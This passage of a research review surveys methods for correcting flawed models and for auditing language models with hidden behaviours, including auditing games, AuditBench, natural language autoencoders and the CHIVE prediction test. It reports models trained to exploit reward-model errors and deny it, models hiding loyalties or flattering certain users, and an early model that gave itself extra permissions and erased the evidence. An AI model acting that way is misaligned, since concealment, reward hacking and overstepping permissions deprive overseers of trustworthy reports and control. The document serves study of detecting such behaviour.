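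Enouen and Galhotra's newer method, CBDebug, uses the expert's judgement to retrain the model as well as to prune it. After she marks a concept such as "beach" as irrelevant to identifying birds, the CBM scores every training image for that concept. A second classifier learns to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and bird labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is its estimate of the probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

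u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each type appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real bird-background pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so with a perfect classifier each such image gets a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of the real pairs, so each gets a weight of 10. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the bird. Because a few images with very large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters some images to further weaken the link between bird and background.

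Enouen and Galhotra report that removing concepts chosen by an expert improved accuracy for the worst group by up to 26% over the original model, and that the method also worked well when a language model chose the concepts. The expert judges one concept, and the concept bottleneck model (CBM) turns that judgement into a label for every image.

### Removing a concept during training

It may be easier to stop a model from learning a flaw than to remove it later. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. With a single direction v of length 1, each activation h becomes

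h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h·v = 3, and subtracting 3v from h gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v. Training can't use that direction to reduce the model's errors, but someone first has to find a direction that represents the concept.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data showed one trait they wanted the model to learn and one they didn't. In one experiment, they trained the model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted it to answer in French without becoming harmful in general, as models can when they are trained on bad advice in one narrow area.

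A method that never represents the unwanted trait did worst overall, even though the researchers picked its best setting for each experiment. It penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on neutral prompts. CAFT also did worse on average than the best methods. The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

In their own method, the researchers train a small add-on to display the unwanted trait, keep it attached while the model learns the task, and then remove it. Because the add-on already supplies the trait, training does less to instill it in the rest of the model. In three experiments, the model couldn't or wouldn't display the trait on request, and a written instruction to display it during training was among the least effective remedies. The add-on worked in all three because it learns the trait from examples.

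Creating these examples can still depend on naming the flaw. For the French experiment, the researchers described the flaw in words to the model that wrote the data, a separate model they asked to add extreme misalignment to 5,000 ordinary answers.

### Correcting a model with examples

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a simple repair, retraining the model's last layer, often works without anyone inspecting the model's features. They used 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, of which only 240 showed a waterbird on a land background or a landbird on a water background. An ordinary network relied on the background, and so got about 75% right on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

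But the network had also learned to recognise the birds. Even when trained only on photographs with matching backgrounds, which lowered its accuracy in the worst group to 38%, it reached 94% on birds shown against plain grey. The problem was mostly in the last layer, which sets the weight of each feature.

In a toy version, let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer computes b + 2g, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model classifies it as a landbird. Kirichenko and colleagues replace this layer with one trained on a small set in which all four combinations are equally common. The background doesn't help predict the bird in that set, so the new layer might compute 2b + 0.1g, which gives the same bird a score of 1.9.

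| Task (spurious cue) | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradictory sentences (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

To build the balanced set, someone has to suspect that the background matters and record it for each photograph, though nobody has to find it inside the network. The method still needs the human concept, but in the data instead of the model. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for this problem use such group labels, even if only to choose their settings. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) objects that relying on these labels is impractical for realistic problems, which may have many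 spurious cues.

Retraining the last layer also can't add features the network lacks. Ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to only 34%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method could improve results for the worst-performing group but left models susceptible to spurious cues.

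### Doing without group labels

Later methods try to find the useful examples automatically. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 extension by Qiu and colleagues that retrains the last layer on ordinary held-out examples and gives more weight to those with high error. If a model relies on the background, photographs of waterbirds on land will tend to have high error, so they get more weight without anyone having to say what they have in common.

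This is the best case for correcting a model without naming its flaw. The overseer supplies only the labels, and the model's errors show which examples to give extra weight. But a photograph can also have a high error because the bird is hard to see or the label is wrong, and giving extra weight to mislabelled photographs would make the model worse.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also needs no labels for the spurious cue. It assumes that spurious features correlate more strongly with the answer than real evidence does, and makes the classifier less sensitive to the features with the strongest correlations. That assumption would be dangerous for knee X-rays, because joint space narrowing is part of the definition of the grade and so probably correlates with it more strongly than any artefact does. The method would then suppress the evidence a radiologist wants the model to use. *SGD Provably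 Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes many repair methods as resting on "tenuous assumptions" about how networks learn spurious features, such as that networks learn them faster or that the fault lies only in the last layer.

So these methods replace a judgement about one flaw with a general assumption about what flaws look like. They can repair problems that nobody has noticed if the assumption holds, but if it doesn't, the overseer has no named concept she can use to work out what the method has suppressed.

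### Explanations that people and models edit together

People may know that a model's reasoning is wrong without knowing exactly what should replace it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, which lets a user and a model revise the same explanation. It approximates a neural network with a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the living area above this size?" The user can rewrite the tree, and the system turns her version back into a network. CoExplain can then adjust her thresholds or reorganise the tree to fit the data, and she controls how far it may depart from her version.

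In a preliminary study, 14 students wrote their own rules. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and many struggled to choose thresholds. One student said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

For the main study, the researchers split each of three datasets into two parts with different patterns. They trained the AI on one part and gave participants a guideline rule based on the other, so the AI and the guideline conflicted at first. Fifteen people could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them without help, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help. Each person predicted the AI's answers for 20 cases per task.

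| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

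People who could edit the rules predicted the AI much better, but they were partly predicting rules they had written, so this doesn't show that they would understand an unfamiliar model better. The gain on the guideline data was large, but the type of explanation had no statistically significant overall effect on prediction.

Whether the edits count as corrections depends on where the model will be used. With CoExplain's help, accuracy rose by 26 points on the guideline data and fell by nine on the original data. The researchers had made sure participants' knowledge matched the guideline data. An overseer with mistaken beliefs would build them into the model just as easily, a risk Chen and colleagues warn about. The help with thresholds is more promising, because the overseer can choose which factors matter and use the data to set the threshold values.

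### What a name adds

A model can be corrected without naming its flaw if the data contains examples where the flaw causes errors. The biographies that Marks and colleagues used had no such examples. Every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so no choice of weights could separate gender from profession. A person who could recognise features about gender still raised accuracy for the worst group from 24% to 89%, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

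Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about advanced language models. If people reward whatever they approve of, a model that behaves well and one that only seeks approval may earn the same reward on every training example. An overseer who could recognise a feature for "what the reviewer wants to hear" could try to remove it with SHIFT, although nobody has shown that SHIFT works on a flaw like this.

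Naming a flaw also lets other people dispute the diagnosis. A colleague can look through the 55 deleted features and object that one of them responds to midwifery, which is evidence about the profession. Anyone can likewise ask why the researchers balanced the backgrounds of the photographs and not the lighting. A list of photographs with high errors offers no reason to dispute until someone works out what the photographs share. People who know the cause of a flaw can also sometimes fix it at its source, as when researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples.

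But naming a flaw doesn't prove that the repair worked. The users in the pruning replication presumably had reasons for their choices, but their edits still lowered accuracy. Marks and colleagues repaired their classifier without examples of male nurses and female professors, but they needed those examples to test it.

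## Do interpretability tools help investigators find hidden behaviour?

Marks and colleagues could test their repair because they knew from the start that gender was the flaw. Someone who inspects a new model usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can measure uplift, or how much better investigators do with a tool than without it.

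### A model that tried to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with human investigators. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, which scores their answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it never to admit this objective.

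Four teams investigated the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open exploration, every team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded. All three found the small set of documents about reward models, which gave them the full list of errors.

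The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that activated. One feature responded to text about reward model errors, and the training examples that activated it most were the documents the team needed.

This result is weaker evidence for readable features than it appears, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning found the same documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so the team may not have extracted anything the model was hiding. The SAE was more useful when the researchers started from a particular symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for that recipe only turns up more recipes, but some of the features active while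 the model was writing it concerned reward model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Anthropic concluded that the work doesn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. A real model's faults also may not come from a small set of documents.

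### Thirteen sets of tools

Unlike a person, an AI investigator can play the same auditing game repeatedly without remembering the answer, so researchers can use it to compare tools over hundreds of attempts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

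The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. This standard is generous because an overseer given ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right. Each of the 13 tool configurations had 16 runs on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

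| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Another tool has it write what a user might say next, and prefilling has it continue an answer whose opening words the investigator has chosen. A helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool, which is evidently why these tools do best.

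One model, for example, gave glowing feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write users' messages, it wrote messages in which the users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator sent these messages back to the model, saw its feedback become enthusiastic, and worked out the behaviour.

The five tools that use activations helped mainly with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. Tools that helped on easy models often hurt performance on models with stronger training against confessing. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful. Sheshadri and colleagues report that activation oracles raised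 the success rate on the easier models from 0% to 88% when the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation.

All of these tools gave the investigator output in English, so readability alone can't explain the ranking. The best tools produced examples of the model's behaviour, while SAEs and oracles described what its activations represented. An investigator who sees a model praise one group of people and not another has observed the hidden behaviour, while one who reads the feature label "AI governance and oversight" knows the subject but still has to find out what the model does about it.

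The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the activation tools. The SAEs and oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model kept writing new prompts and could take hints from the investigator. A behaviour that appears only with certain users might not have shown up in those activations. A fairer test would run an oracle on the helper's prompts too.

### Evidence that the investigator couldn't use

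Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

They give three reasons for this. The investigator often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary chat. It had trouble separating useful outputs from noise, especially when a tool made a model look misaligned in ways it wasn't. And it sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental.

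The gap matters for any claim that a readout is informative. Someone who already knows that a model opposes AI regulation will notice a feature about regulation at once, but an investigator who doesn't know this has to pick it out of a long list, where dozens of other features might look equally suspicious. The investigator here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model. A more capable one might do better with the same lists, but a human overseer with little time could easily do worse.

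### Secrets that oracles and NLAs revealed

Activation oracles do better when the investigator knows what to ask. The oracle clearly beat earlier interpretability tools on models that hid a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues also tested it on a model that followed encoded instructions hidden in its prompt and refused to reveal them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. A third task was to identify the gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

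On two of these three tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that didn't use activations, which was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is". The oracle's question for the first task was "What is the secret word in this text?", so whoever asked it had to know that there was a secret and that it was a word, which an auditor of a new model would rarely know.

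Investigators can use NLAs without asking a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the reward model game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and gave it no training data. NLAs raised the investigator's success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. In a typical success, the investigator got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and read that the behaviour was an instance of "known reward model biases".

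SAEs didn't help this time. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks. The researchers had trained both the SAEs and the NLA on general text that left out the invented documents. The NLA probably succeeded anyway because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned from those documents.

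The result is encouraging because the human team without training data had failed, but it depended on which layer the researchers chose to read. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model errors. NLAs that read a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through, mentioned some of the quirks but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had to try several layers, each with its own expensive NLA.

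The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the investigator found. It mainly helped the investigator connect them to a cause. It gave no benefit when the investigator could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. Having the right concept to search for helped more than having more data. Investigators who could search all the training data did worse than those who could search only the early part, because they expected misalignment to come from later training and mostly looked there.

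Describing a model's activations may take less computation than it first appeared. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied 4.7 million descriptions of activations from conversations involving concealment or prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). On three of four datasets, describing 5% of token positions was nearly as likely to produce a description about the concealment or injection as describing all of them. A simple method that chose positions from the structure of the chat usually worked better than methods that used signals from the model's computation. The tool-to-agent gap suggests that an investigator might still overlook such a description.

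### Predicting what an edit will do

Auditing games with artificial flaws may make interpretability tools look more useful than they are. If researchers train a model to hide the word "moon", its activations may represent the moon even in unrelated conversations. An investigator can then find the flaw by looking for concepts unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, so it is harder to pick out from the many other concepts the prompt brings up.

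*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the tools on behaviour that nobody trained in deliberately. Its automated system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes various edits to the prompt and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

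In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma was wrong in only 1 of 30 responses.

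These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and, without running the edit, estimates the probability that a given edit will change how often the behaviour occurs. In some conditions it can also query the model's activations up to five times, using an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

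| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. More queries, more token positions per query and an overnight search for better instructions didn't help either.

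Karvonen and colleagues base their diagnosis mainly on the NLA. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were usually already in the conversation given to the predictor. The missing information was the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only three (0.6%) had an NLA description stating that one caused the other. Looser clues to the connection appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

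A plausible description can distract from the cause. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Its estimate of the probability that the change would have an effect fell from 56% to 32%, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

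This was part of a pattern in which Opus tended to conclude that there was no cause when the NLA's descriptions didn't point to one. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit with a simpler test. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. A judge had to decide from an NLA description whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training. Changes to the method that raised most other scores, such as letting the NLA read several layers at once, didn't raise them. One possible reason is that activations contain little information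 about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### What the test may miss

Most of the behaviours that CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for a tool to find. People who audit real models can also focus on the few outputs that are unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE measures the average benefit over many ordinary cases. The test also excludes steering and other changes to activations, because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict.

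Auditors also often want to know what a model represented rather than what would have changed its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and an overseer would want to know that regardless of what caused the clean-up. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model represented often imply a prediction. For example, "The model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have gone ahead had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, and note that most published case studies don't report how much an auditor could have learned from the conversation alone.

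The predictors were also far more capable than the models they were reading about, so the tools probably had less to add. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A tool that helps a weak overseer may therefore add nothing for a strong one, but overseers of the most capable models won't be far more capable than the models they oversee.

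Karvonen and colleagues argue that a good model can often suggest the explanation for a behaviour without an interpretability tool. This would make the tools less useful even for suggesting explanations that other methods then test. They described four puzzling behaviours that researchers had explained with NLAs, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their top five guesses. For the Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1 named faulty training data of the right kind among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally given hints. Still, the result weakens the best example of an NLA finding something nobody would have thought of. If plausible explanations are easy to find, an overseer mostly needs help choosing between them, which is what CHIVE tests.

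### Scores for feature labels

Developers can't run an auditing game every time they change a tool, so they use quicker scores. In a common method for SAE features, they give a language model a feature's label and a piece of text with some words marked. The model predicts whether the marked words fit the label, and the label gets a high score if these predictions match where the feature is active.

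In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Xupeng Chen found that it is possible to score very well on this test without reading the label. The test items came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features. Its examples of an active feature were usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counted the marks did nearly as well (0.969).

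A high score therefore isn't enough to show that a label is good. The language models may not have used the rule themselves, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Chen suggests comparing each score with that of the best rule that ignores the label, and with the score after shuffling the labels among features. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity when it used the real labels and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. So the labels carried information, though the correlation was modest.

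*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the label score along with other common measures of SAE quality. Scoring the same SAE five times gave almost identical results, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But the score couldn't reliably distinguish four similar SAE designs, because chance differences between training runs affected it more than the design did. Chanin checked some other measures against artificial data in which the true features were known, but couldn't check the label score this way because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

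The automated version of SHIFT, a measure closer to practical use, did worse. When it deleted the 500 features most associated with the bias, the score fell as the SAE received more training, as though an untrained SAE were better. Chanin advises against using this measure. The task used to test a tool therefore needs checking too, and such a test isn't automatically better than scoring the tool's labels.

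None of this work directly tests whether investigators do better with SAEs that have better label scores, and related evidence gives little reason to assume they do. In AuditBench, tools with informative outputs often failed to help. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA's reconstruction score improved throughout training, while its descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the technique behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using that reward briefly at the end made them more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

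The label score is also the wrong measure for many audits. It measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but an investigator trying to find out why a model added chocolate to an omelette needs to know what the model does when the feature is switched off.

### When the overseer is an AI

The investigators in AuditBench and CHIVE were AI systems, which changes the argument about whose concepts a readout should use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that AI agents can search, group and summarise NLA descriptions from many activations. An AI could also read labels for all 16,384 features of the radiology SAE without spending 16 years on them. It might not need the readout to be in English, because Gemma's odd use of "lack" also shortened Gemini's answers, so one model can apparently respond to another's associations when people can't.

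A human overseer still has to decide what to do with the AI's report, so she has to be able to check its evidence. She doesn't need to share every concept the investigator used. Suppose an AI investigator notices an unnamed feature in Gemma, suspects that the names "max" and "min" are causing errors, and reports that changing the names reduced the errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. The overseer can repeat that experiment without knowing anything about the feature. In a report on the reward model game, the investigator can point her to the documents that taught the model its objective.

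This doesn't work when the report is about something that nobody can observe separately, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Then the wording of the readout is most of the evidence. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat an NLA description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be easy to make. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA revealed suspicion of a test in fewer conversations than reading the model's written reasoning did. The researchers had applied the NLA to only 50 tokens of each long response, so they could easily miss the short passage where the model stated its suspicion.

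The AI overseer may also misread the tool's output. In CHIVE, all three predictors could query the same NLA about the same conversations. Access barely changed the results for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654. A person who relied on Gemini's report would have been better off if Gemini hadn't seen the NLA's descriptions, even though she could have read them all herself. Developers therefore need to test the tool together with the AI that will use it and the person who will read the report. The studies with AI investigators evaluated only the AI's answers, not whether those answers helped a person make better decisions.
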